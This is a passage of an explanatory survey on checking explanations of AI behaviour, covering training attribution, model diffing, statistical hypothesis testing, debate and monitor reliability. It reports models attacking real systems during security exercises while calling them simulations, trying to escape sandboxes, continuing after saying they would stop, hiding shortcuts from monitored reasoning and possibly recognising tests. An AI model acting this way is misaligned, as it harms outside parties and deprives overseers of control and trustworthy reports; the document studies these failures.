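A more pragmatic reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique, as long as it predicts what the model will do or helps people control it. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. How much non-uniqueness matters depends on what the investigator claims. In the Dallas example, replacing the Texas feature changed Claude's answer, and that remains true even if other explanations of the circuit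 fit equally well. Non-uniqueness is a much bigger problem for the claim that the model finds capitals by one particular series of steps, because a different series might pass all the same tests.

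## Tracing a behavior to its training

Editing a prompt or altering activations shows how the finished model works, but not how it came to work that way. Two models with different training could respond identically to every edit. In the randomNum example from Karvonen and colleagues, edits showed that misleading parameter names caused Gemma's mistake, but not which training examples made the model rely on those names.

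To test a claim about training, an investigator can compare the model before and after a training stage, search the training data, check which outputs the reward favored, or retrain the model without the suspected cause. Retraining is the most direct test but usually the most expensive, so the other methods mainly help the investigator decide what to leave out when retraining.

### OpenAI's goblins

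Over several generations, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors increasingly often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward used in *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned higher rewards.

People noticed the behavior. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked for the check to include them. The check showed that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent.

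After another increase with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that the goblins were concentrated in replies to users who had selected a personality called Nerdy. This personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of mentions of "goblin". Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses allows a comparison between Nerdy and everything else:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78.

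A Nerdy response therefore contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

OpenAI used this to rule out the explanation that the models had merely picked up an internet trend, since the goblins should then have been spread more evenly. Other explanations are still possible. The instructions for Nerdy call for "playful use of language", which might lead a model to mention goblins without any special training, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games. But neither easily explains why mentions kept rising from one release to the next, and the researchers began to suspect the training that teaches models to adopt a personality.

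With help from its coding agent, Codex, OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither, so differences between tasks couldn't explain the result. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets. A reward unaffected by those words would do so in about half. Codex helped identify this reward, but people had already noticed the behavior and suspected the personality training. OpenAI doesn't report how large the score differences were or whether other whimsical words had the same advantage. The reward may explain why the models became more playful, but not why they mentioned goblins rather than wizards.

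The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the model also mentioned goblins without them. OpenAI tracked how often goblins came up during training, with and without the instructions, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to other responses. This evidence is correlational, since a separate cause, such as other training data full of goblins, could have raised both rates.

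OpenAI suggests that a feedback loop helped the habit spread. Some rewarded outputs mention goblins, some of these are used as examples in later training, and the model then mentions goblins even more. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. These mentions make the loop plausible but don't show that the examples came from Nerdy outputs.

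The fix doesn't settle the question either, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data at the same time. If goblins disappear from later models, nobody will know which change was responsible. GPT-5.5, whose training began before OpenAI found the cause, never launched with the Nerdy personality and still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. That is consistent with the feedback loop, but also with an unrelated cause. Telling these explanations apart would require training four versions of a model: one with both the reward and the creature examples, one with only the reward, one with only the examples, and one with neither.

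Outsiders had much less evidence than OpenAI. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes a small test that asked five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins in one of ten replies, and the three later models never did. The sample is too small to contradict the opposite trend that OpenAI found, because zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate as high as 31 percent. OpenAI could find the pattern because it had records of ordinary use, outputs from training and the reward.

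### Searching the data and retraining

An AI system can also search the training data for possible causes. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, built a tool called TURF that does this for Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released all its training data. It works as follows:

1. A language model lists ten attributes of every training prompt, such as "uses formal vocabulary", and ten of every training response, such as "provides code examples".
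2. When Tülu 3 gives an inappropriate reply, TURF identifies the attributes of the reply that make it inappropriate.
3. It finds the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data and counts which kinds of prompts they came from.
4. The attribute of the user's prompt with the highest count becomes the suspected trigger.

Tülu 3 sometimes writes unrequested code when a prompt uses formal language. TURF found formal, elaborate vocabulary in 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate", for instance, appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85 percent of those uses come from one coding dataset.

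Counts like these only show a correlation, so Murray and colleagues tested another case by retraining. When a user asks Tülu 3 when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it wrongly replies that he didn't invent it. The training data contains about 250 prompts such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", with responses that correctly reject the premise. The researchers varied the number of these examples, and models trained on fewer of them rejected true facts less often. Adding examples that confirmed true inventions also helped, but this is weaker evidence about the cause because such examples would probably help whatever the cause was. Leaving out the larger dataset that taught the model to push back against users also lowered the rate, so the 250 examples were probably not the only cause. These experiments didn't repeat the full reinforcement learning stage.

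Prompt edits can still test a prediction that follows from a claim about training. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which ask for very short answers. Tülu 3 then used 70 percent fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 14 percent, while Qwen2-7B hardly changed. This supports the claim that Tülu 3's training data caused the problem, although the two models differ in many other ways.

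In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) taught a model to answer prompts containing the invented word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", then reinforced the behavior by giving bonus rewards to some of the outputs that contained "QZXBT". Retraining without the boosted outputs lowered the behavior rate by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Nautiyal also added an important control, retraining with the same number of other outputs removed at random. This had no effect, so the drop didn't come simply from having less data. In the first run, the model retrained without the boosted outputs still gave the planted answer about 65 percent of the time, because ten examples in an earlier training stage had already introduced the association.

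Identifying the responsible outputs without retraining would take less computation. Some methods attempt this using gradients, which indicate how each output pushes the model's weights during training. They favor outputs that push in the same direction as the behavior. On Nautiyal's main test, these methods found the boosted outputs four to five times as often as chance. But ranking the training steps by gradient size alone, without any information about the behavior, worked about as well, so the methods had mostly identified when the model was learning rather than which outputs had taught it the behavior.

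Retraining has to be repeated because its results vary. Three of Nautiyal's training runs with identical settings ended with behavior rates of 100, 40 and 70 percent. A 30-point drop after a single retraining run could easily be chance. Training each of the goblin experiment's four versions three times would take 12 runs.

### Comparing models before and after training

If developers have kept the model from before a training stage, they can compare it with the later model to look for what changed, even when they don't know what to expect. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out that ordinary tests can only find the problems their designers thought of.

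*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods for describing how two models differ. Both start with the models' responses to the same 1,000 user prompts. In the simple method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of responses, a program groups similar differences, and the language model writes one hypothesis per group. The other method uses a sparse autoencoder to find features that are active more often on one model's responses than on the other's.

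A judge model then tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. For each hypothesis, it recorded how often the described behavior appeared (frequency) and how often the behavior came from the model the hypothesis specified (accuracy). The simple method performed about as well as the autoencoder on both measures, and its hypotheses were more general. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the simple method's hypothesis was that the newer one used tables to organize information, while the autoencoder method's was that it used more of the characters that draw tables. A direct count found tables in 13.9 percent of the newer model's responses and 0.7 percent of the older one's. This confirms the difference but doesn't show which change in training caused it.

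Both methods failed on a version of Gemma that researchers had trained to assume the user is a woman. The methods detected only a side effect, that its responses had become shorter and less detailed. The assumption never appeared explicitly in the responses to these prompts, so comparing those responses could not have revealed it.

An investigator that writes its own prompts might have discovered the assumption, for example by asking for advice on clothes. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes such an investigator, but that investigator also missed the assumption and reported side effects instead. Google DeepMind attributes the miss to the planted model having so many other differences. This is a reasonable defense of the investigator's accuracy, but a developer looking for hidden bias would still have missed the assumption.

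The investigator rarely reported differences between two identical models. In tests with hidden instructions, it was better at identifying how behavior changed than what triggered the change. In one success, similar to the Russian case, a model answered English prompts in French if they had fewer than 30 words. The investigator correctly reported that short prompts caused the switch and placed the limit at around 175 characters.

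Developers can also compare the models' weights or next-word predictions. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tests one method of each kind on AuditBench. The first subtracts the original model's weights from the trained model's and keeps only the strongest pattern in the difference. It greatly improved results on models that had learned their behavior from documents, but hardly helped with models that had learned from transcripts. The second amplifies the differences between the two models' predictions, which can bring out words that the trained model would rarely produce. It performed as well as the first method and also worked when the original model was replaced with one instructed to behave safely. As with text completion, the gap in results between documents and transcripts is a reason for caution about natural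 behaviors, which may lack the readable traces that Minder and colleagues found.

### AI-written hypotheses about a training run

Comparing only the first and last versions of a model leaves out what happened in between. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) had AI systems suggest how Qwen3-235B's behavior changed as it was trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances and sometimes betray their allies.

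The hypotheses came from three sources. For the first, one language model summarized the game records and another wrote hypotheses based on the summaries. The second was a set of sparse autoencoder features that became more or less active on the model's text as training progressed. The third was groups of related features, which a language model put together. To test a hypothesis, Yan and colleagues gave judge models one short excerpt from early in training and one from late in training, and asked which was which. A hypothesis passed if it significantly improved their answers.

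| Source of the hypotheses | Passed the test | Experts found helpful | Improved people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing model | 21% (3 of 14) | 90% | 1 of 6 |
| Single features | 45% (9 of 20) | 63% | Not tested |
| Groups of features | 90% (26 of 29) | 85% | 7 of 12 |

The experts, three developers of the Diplomacy training environment, gave their highest ratings to the source that did worst with the judge models. In a separate study, 32 volunteers tried the same task. They were right 48 percent of the time without a hypothesis and between 0 and 100 percent with one, depending on the hypothesis. The results for individual hypotheses are unreliable because each received only about 15 responses. Still, a hypothesis can sound useful to experts without helping anyone recognize the behavior.

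The test puts the summarizing model at a disadvantage because its hypotheses often concern strategy over a whole game, which is hard to recognize in a 250-token excerpt. The pass rates are also hard to interpret. None of the three examples the paper lists for the summarizing model is individually statistically significant (*p*-values range from 0.65 to 0.75), nor is any of the three for single features.

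Even a hypothesis that passes only describes a change. The hypothesis that the model increasingly wrote as if it were Napoleon helped judges recognize late excerpts, but it doesn't explain why training encouraged the role. The model also began sending duplicate messages, probably because the reward included 0.02 points per message. It began writing duplicate diary entries too, which earned nothing. As with the goblins, a rewarded habit seems to have spread to unrewarded situations, and the evidence is again that both increased together. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they left causal relationships largely untested.

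### Repair as a test of the diagnosis

Repairing a fault seems like a good way to confirm its cause. *EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an investigator that combines diagnosis and repair. It examines a model's errors, writes hypotheses about their causes, and chooses a statistical test for each hypothesis before running it. Each result is "supported", "refuted" or "inconclusive". The investigator then looks for a repair, starting with changes to the prompt, and compares the repaired model with the original on new cases. Accuracy, averaged over the tasks in each category, improved by 1.4 to 10.9 percentage points for all four model families on text, image and audio tasks.

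In one case, Gemma often misread charts. The tests supported two hypotheses, one of them about calculation errors. A repair that had the model transcribe the chart and then zoom in to refine its reading raised accuracy from 49.2 to 79.7 percent. On a set of questions about audio recordings, the tests supported none of the hypotheses. They refuted the hypothesis that the model was relying on language patterns and were inconclusive on two others. The investigator still found a repair. Having the model verify its answer before committing to it raised accuracy from 43.0 to 60.2 percent.

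A repair can work even if nobody has found the cause. Checking an answer can catch mistakes whether they come from misheard audio, careless reasoning or a misread question. Liu and colleagues describe the audio case as a repair without a confirmed mechanism, and warn against assuming that a successful repair confirms one.

Even when a diagnosis has support, a successful repair may add little evidence for it. Suppose a repair makes the model more careful in general, so that it has a 90 percent chance of working if the diagnosis is right and a 60 percent chance if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, success multiplies the odds in favor of the diagnosis by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If the repair had only a 5 percent chance of working under a wrong diagnosis, success would multiply the odds by 18. A good repair test therefore changes the suspected cause and as little else as possible. A repair can also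 fail because it was badly designed, even if the diagnosis is right.

EvalRx's diagnoses are also weakly supported because the investigator tested its hypotheses on the same cases that had suggested them. There were too few errors to set some aside. Even a test fixed in advance can still pick up the accidental pattern that suggested the hypothesis. The new cases used at the end test whether the repair works, not whether the diagnosis is correct. Liu and colleagues also haven't compared their method with a search for repairs that uses as much compute but skips diagnosis, so the gains don't show that diagnosis helped.

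The repairs in these cases changed the prompt or the software around the model, so they couldn't test a claim about training. OpenAI's temporary fix for GPT-5.5 couldn't either. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress mentions of goblins, which could work whether the mentions came from the Nerdy reward, the training examples or the internet.

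## Checking an explanation that no one can confirm directly

Prompt edits, altered activations and retraining all test an explanation by changing the proposed cause, which isn't always practical. A behavior may depend on hours of the model's own earlier actions, so that no single edit isolates the cause, and retraining a frontier model to test one idea may cost too much. There may also be more evidence than any person can read, so people have to rely on other models to collect and judge it. Anthropic faced all these difficulties in 2026.

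### A model that took the real internet for a simulation

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions while repeatedly calling its surroundings a simulation in its written reasoning. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for further cases and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged.

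In July, Anthropic said that the models apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. By September, Anthropic considered this claim too strong because its only evidence was what Claude had written about its own beliefs. Its new explanation is that Mythos 5 interpreted evidence in a biased way to justify continuing, and was reckless enough to continue when harm was possible.

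The main evidence for bias comes from showing Mythos 5's observations from the incident to fresh copies of the model, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79 percent of the observations to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognized a sign of the real internet in about 1 percent of its actions. It attributed what it saw to the simulation in 72 percent and did not address whether the systems were real in 27 percent.

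This comparison isn't quite fair to the model. The fresh copies answered a direct question, and they hadn't read a prompt that ruled out internet access. Someone with good reason to expect a simulation can sensibly take a realistic detail as a sign that the simulation is good. Suppose the odds start at 99 to 1 in favor of a simulation, and each observation is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After one observation, the odds are still about 50 to 1 for a simulation. After ten independent observations, they would be about 10 to 1 for the real internet. But the observations weren't independent, because one very good simulation would explain them all.

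Another result is harder to explain innocently. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged that they might in up to 88 percent of its answers shortly after committing to its plan, but in only about 15 percent by action 250. The prompt stayed the same, so it can't explain the decline on its own.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the transcript with edited evidence. When it added stronger signs of the real internet just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replies mentioning that the internet might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. The model still went ahead about 45 percent of the time, as it had without the edit. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the model from carrying out the original plan, and even then it looked for a simulated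 alternative in 22 percent of replays. Merely believing that the target might be real therefore did little to change what the model did.

The researchers suspect that the model continued partly because it had already started. A reminder of the task's limits stopped it in 90 percent of replays when the reminder came right before the model's decision, but in only 40 percent when three of the model's own turns separated the two. But any instruction might have less effect the further back it appears. One test would be to replace those three turns with unrelated text of the same length. If the reminder again stopped the model in only about 40 percent of replays, the model's having already started would not explain the drop.

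The explanation is weakest on why Mythos 5 behaved worse than other models. On Anthropic's test of biased reasoning, where 10 is the worst score, Mythos 5 averaged about 4 and the older Opus 4.6 did somewhat worse. But in a simulated version of the security exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs and Opus 4.6 in 21 percent. If biased reasoning were the main cause, we would expect Opus 4.6 to take such actions more often than Mythos 5. Mythos 5 may be better at finding harmful options, or the test may miss the kind of bias that mattered.

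Anthropic found no single root cause in training. A version of Mythos 5 trained on more tasks that reward respecting limits, such as giving up when a task is impossible, averaged about 2.8 on the same test. Like other successful repairs, this one doesn't show what caused the problem.

The same method gave a clearer answer for Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. The model might not have realized the company was real, or it might have assumed it had permission. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. The model engaged the target in 69 percent of replays without this evidence and 67 percent with it. A notice that access was not allowed reduced the rate to 23 percent, and an explicit prohibition from the user reduced it to zero. The permission explanation was better than the other at predicting which edits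 would change the model's behavior. No edit has distinguished as clearly between the explanations for Mythos 5.

### Practicing on questions with known answers

If nobody can check an answer directly, it may still be possible to check the method that produced it. Karvonen and colleagues observe that interpretability tools are most useful where no other method can confirm their results. For example, the documents that Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 describe using such tools to investigate whether a model recognized a test without saying so or was thinking about its grader. Nobody knows how far to trust the tools in these cases because the right answers are unknown.

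Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend a *proxy*, a set of questions with the same form but known answers, and they intend their CHIVE claims to serve as one. A good score may show that a tool has become more reliable, while a poor score is a bad sign for the harder cases. A good score isn't useful in itself, because anyone with access to the target model could just run the prompt edit.

The researchers' main caveat is that a proxy is useful only to the extent that it overlaps with the real questions. They see some reason for optimism, because many of their prompt edits work by changing how the model represents its input, such as how it interprets an ambiguous sentence. Interpretability tools are supposed to reveal such changes.

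A poor score may still be weaker evidence about the hard cases than it seems. In CHIVE, predictors did fairly well from the conversation alone, so the tools had limited room to help. In the Mythos 5 transcript, the written reasoning may be misleading, so a tool that detected hidden doubt could help much more.

A closer proxy for the incident would be a model that researchers had trained to give false reasons for its actions, like some of the Pando models. An investigator could apply all of Anthropic's methods to it, and the researchers could count how often the investigator found the true reason. This would test how the methods work together, including how the investigator weighs conflicting results. The planted behavior may still be easier or harder to explain than a natural one.

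### Predicting behavior in new situations

An explanation of one incident should also predict what the model does elsewhere. Anthropic built several simulated scenarios that can test this, though it designed them after the incidents. If Mythos 5 is reckless in pursuing its tasks, it should also be reckless outside security exercises. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary of its isolated environment in 59 percent of runs on software and data tasks that it couldn't complete otherwise, which supports the explanation. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70 percent of runs, even though Anthropic's text describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try.

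In another scenario, based on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, Mythos 5 never carried out the attack, whereas a version of Opus 4.8 trained to exploit flaws in its rewards did so in 38 percent of runs. Recklessness alone therefore doesn't predict when Mythos 5 will cause harm. A good explanation would have to specify the circumstances in which it does.

A deeper problem is that the simulations can't distinguish a model that talks itself into believing it is in a simulation from one that is good at recognizing simulations. Whenever a model took severely harmful actions in the simulated security exercise, it had written that the situation was fake in some way. That fits Anthropic's explanation, but in the exercise the model was right. Only observations from real systems could separate the two possibilities, and nobody should let a model attack real systems to collect them.

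Predictions are also more convincing when investigators write them down before testing them. Besides the statistical test, Liu and colleagues require EvalRx to specify in advance which cases a hypothesis covers and the direction and minimum size of the expected effect. They also label evidence from observed associations differently from evidence from interventions. By that standard, the edited replays are stronger evidence than the descriptions of Mythos 5's activations, because editing a replay is an intervention.

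### False explanations as controls

A judge that accepts a true explanation may accept any plausible one. Researchers can test for this by mixing in explanations they know to be false. The plausible false claims in CHIVE work well for this. For the Mythos 5 incident, a good control would be the claim that the model continued because it thought it had permission. Evidence from Opus 4.7 supports this explanation, so it sounds reasonable, but a careful judge should notice that the evidence comes from a different model.

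Controls are useful for tools too. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to look for signs that a model was making up justifications. It asked an internal research model that was involved in another of the incidents whether it would proceed if it knew for certain that its target was real. The model said no in 225 of 300 answers, but continued with its task anyway in 210 of those. The autoencoder's descriptions consistently mentioned rationalization in 10 of the 210. As a control, Anthropic examined answers in which the model acknowledged that the target was real and stopped, and found no reliable signal of rationalization.

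The control makes the finding only slightly more credible, because only 15 of the 225 answers to this question did not continue. If the true rate of the signal were the same in both groups, about 5 percent, a group of 15 would show no signal about half the time. The comparison may have included answers to other questions, which would make it stronger. As Anthropic points out, similar descriptions of Mythos 5's activations, such as "building a justification for continuing", may merely summarize the text that the model is writing.

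Controls can also be too easy to reject. Researchers often create them by shuffling data, which destroys every relationship in it. A wrong explanation of a model's behavior is usually close to the truth, because it names something that occurs with the real cause. A judge could reject every shuffled control and still accept most of these wrong explanations.

### Adding up evidence from several tests

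Even if no single experiment can settle a question, several imperfect ones may do so together. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, describe a system that adds up such evidence while limiting the risk of a false alarm. They call it POPPER, after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that experiments can refute a hypothesis but never prove it. It works as follows:

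1. An AI agent chooses a measurable consequence of the hypothesis and states the *null hypothesis*, which describes what the data should look like if there is no effect.
2. A language model checks whether the test is relevant to the main hypothesis.
3. Another agent runs the test and reports a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true.
4. POPPER converts the p-value into an *e-value*, a measure of evidence against the null hypothesis, and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier tests.
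5. It accepts the main hypothesis if the product reaches 1/*α*, where *α* is the acceptable risk of a false alarm. Otherwise it runs another test, up to a fixed limit.

The conversion rule is *e* = *κ* · *p*^(*κ* − 1), where *κ* is a number between 0 and 1. With *κ* = 0.5, this becomes *e* = 1/(2√*p*). Suppose three tests give p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.05:

| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
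|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 5.00 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 2.50 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 2.24 | 28.0 |

For a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the threshold is 1/0.05 = 20, so the third test is enough. Disappointing results count against the hypothesis, because any p-value above 0.25 lowers the product and a p-value of 1 halves it.

To see why the rule works, suppose the null hypothesis is true. All p-values between 0 and 1 are then equally likely, and the average e-value is the integral of *κ* · *p*^(*κ* − 1) from 0 to 1, which is 1. If each test is valid given the earlier results, the product of the e-values also averages at most 1. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 reaches 20 at most 5 percent of the time. This remains true even if the agent checks the product after every test to decide whether to continue, a practice that would invalidate many ordinary statistical methods.

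The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- If the main hypothesis is false, the null hypothesis of every test is true.
- The agent chooses each test without having seen the data it will use, and the p-value is valid given everything the agent has seen before.
- The decision to stop depends only on the results so far.

The first assumption is easy to violate. For example, an explanation might claim that the word "vodka" makes Russian replies more likely. Replacing the word in one prompt or adding it to others would test this, because neither change should affect the likelihood of a Russian reply if the claim is false. Looking for "Russian" in the activations would not test it, because "Russian" could appear there even if "vodka" had no influence on the reply.

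Huang and colleagues measured false alarms by shuffling the columns of real datasets, so that every hypothesis about them was false. They set *α* to 0.1, so the false-alarm rate should have been about 10 percent or less:

| Version | Studies from six fields | Genes affecting interleukin-2 | Genes affecting interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| Without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
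| With an older way of combining p-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |

POPPER accepted between 58 and 64 percent of the true hypotheses. On the interleukin-2 questions, its results did not differ significantly from those of nine computational biologists, and it worked almost ten times as fast.

These results used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, the false-alarm rate on the interleukin-2 questions was 78 percent. Haiku evidently did not meet the assumptions of the mathematics, which were the same for both models. When Huang and colleagues had a model classify 128 failed runs, the most common problem was misinterpreting p-values (35.9 percent), followed by ineffective tests (28.1 percent) and tests that did not follow from the hypothesis (17.2 percent).

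A valid rejection of the null hypothesis can still support the wrong explanation. If every edit that removes "vodka" also makes the prompt less conversational, all the tests share a flaw, and evidence that the word matters may grow with each test even though the word has no effect. More tests help only if they could go wrong in different ways.

### Why a good checker is not enough

How many accepted explanations are wrong depends on the investigator as well as the checker. Suppose an investigator proposes 100 explanations and 30 are right. A checker that accepts 90 percent of right explanations and 20 percent of wrong ones will accept 27 right ones and 14 wrong ones. About a third of the accepted explanations (14 of 41) are then wrong. The problem gets worse as good proposals become rarer:

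| Right explanations among 100 | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Wrong share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 10 | 18% |
| 30 | 27 | 14 | 34% |
| 10 | 9 | 18 | 67% |

With 30 right explanations, getting the checker to accept all of them would hardly help, since 32 percent of the explanations it accepted would still be wrong. Reducing its acceptance of wrong explanations from 20 to 10 percent instead would lower that share to 21 percent.

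Huang and colleagues raise the same issue with an extreme case. If every hypothesis given to POPPER is false, it will rarely accept any, but all those it accepts will be wrong. If 30 percent of proposals were right, and POPPER had the detection and false-alarm rates from their six-field test, about 27 percent of the hypotheses it accepted would be wrong.

Controls can provide the false-acceptance rate for this calculation, but a small set leaves much uncertainty. If a checker accepts 10 of 50 controls, its true rate could be from about 11 to 33 percent. In the example, the share of accepted proposals that are wrong could then be from about a fifth to almost half. The share of all proposals that are right is even harder to know, because nobody can count the right ones in the hard cases.

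An investigator that tests many explanations can also require more evidence for each. If it tests 20, it can keep the chance of any false alarm at 5 percent by dividing *α* by 20, which raises the threshold from 20 to 400. The example with three p-values, which reached 28, would no longer pass. In EvalRx, Liu and colleagues use a less strict method that limits the expected share of false results among the accepted ones.

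### Independent investigators

Another precaution is to have a second checker examine the same evidence without knowing what the first one concluded. In the example, if both checkers must approve an explanation and their errors are independent, the share of accepted explanations that are wrong falls from 34 to 10 percent. If the second checker accepts half of the wrong explanations that the first accepted, the share falls only to 22 percent. If they make all the same mistakes, it stays at 34 percent.

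Related models may well make the same mistakes, since they often share training data and methods. Anthropic tested whether its monitoring system, which uses Claude Opus 4.8, would have noticed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 percent. The test shows that a checker can repeat the target model's mistake. A monitor from another company might have made the same mistake, so the test doesn't prove that the family relationship mattered.

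Removing the reasoning isn't a general solution. In the incident with the internal research model, the monitor raised the alarm only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused. Checking a transcript both with and without the reasoning seems safer than choosing one version.

Investigators from different organizations have more reason to disagree. In a separate incident, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI published an independent report at the same time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organizations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed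 on whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they noticed the evaluation.

The investigators agreed on the counts but disagreed about the cause. More runs of the same test won't show which explanation is right, because both predict good behavior in tests. The explanations differ on what the newer models will do when they don't suspect a test. In its own simulations, Anthropic found that the newer models concluded less often that their surroundings were simulated, which seems to favor better training as the explanation. But a model can recognize a test without writing that down, and Karvonen and colleagues think this kind of question needs a proxy.

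Outside investigators also need access and freedom to publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the limits of one such review for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. A review that relies on a company's own report can find faults in the report's reasoning but not evidence that the company missed. For the four incidents, Anthropic signed a separate agreement that gives METR access to a wide range of transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information.

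### Debate before a weaker judge

A person or a small model may be unable to examine a transcript of almost 1,900 actions but still able to follow an argument about it. In a debate, two strong models defend competing explanations and a weaker judge chooses between them. Each debater has an incentive to point out the other's errors, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone.

The best-known evidence comes from reading comprehension. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without help. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48 to 76 percent. The advantage may not carry over to other tasks. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024),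 Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat direct answering when the debaters had a text the judge lacked, but results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

Explaining an incident resembles the first situation, because the debaters can search a transcript that the judge can't read in full. But in Khan's experiments, the debaters could support their answers with quotations that the system verified. The closest equivalent here would be recorded experimental results. In the Mythos 5 case, one debater could argue that the model sensibly trusted its prompt. The other could reply that the prompt stayed the same while the model's acknowledgment of possible harm fell from 88 to 15 percent. The judge can check both numbers without reading the whole transcript.

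Debate is much less useful when the disagreement is about interpretation. One side could call a sentence in Mythos 5's reasoning an honest mistake while the other calls the same sentence a rationalization, and the judge might side with the better speaker. The judge also couldn't choose the right explanation if neither side defended it. Letting the judge reject both explanations would at least avoid forcing a wrong choice.

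### Training against the checker

Rewarding a model for passing a check makes the check less reliable. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes an accidental case. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who checked only the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement.

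An investigator rewarded for explanations that a judge accepts could similarly learn to leave out whatever makes the judge suspicious, such as failed experiments. The same thing can happen without training if the investigator keeps rewriting rejected explanations. Suppose the judge accepts a wrong explanation 20 percent of the time, independently on each attempt. After five attempts, 67 percent of wrong explanations will have passed. If 30 percent of the original explanations were right, about 61 percent of the accepted ones would be wrong.

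POPPER's guarantee covers repeated tests of one fixed hypothesis, but not a hypothesis that the investigator rewrites after seeing the results. Investigators should therefore record every version, including rejected ones. The people supervising them should also keep some checks out of training and selection, because checks lose their value once they become part of the feedback.

### When the written reasoning disappears

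Written reasoning may become less useful even if nobody trains against it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than they expected.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article by 凤凰网科技 about the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take such a student about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

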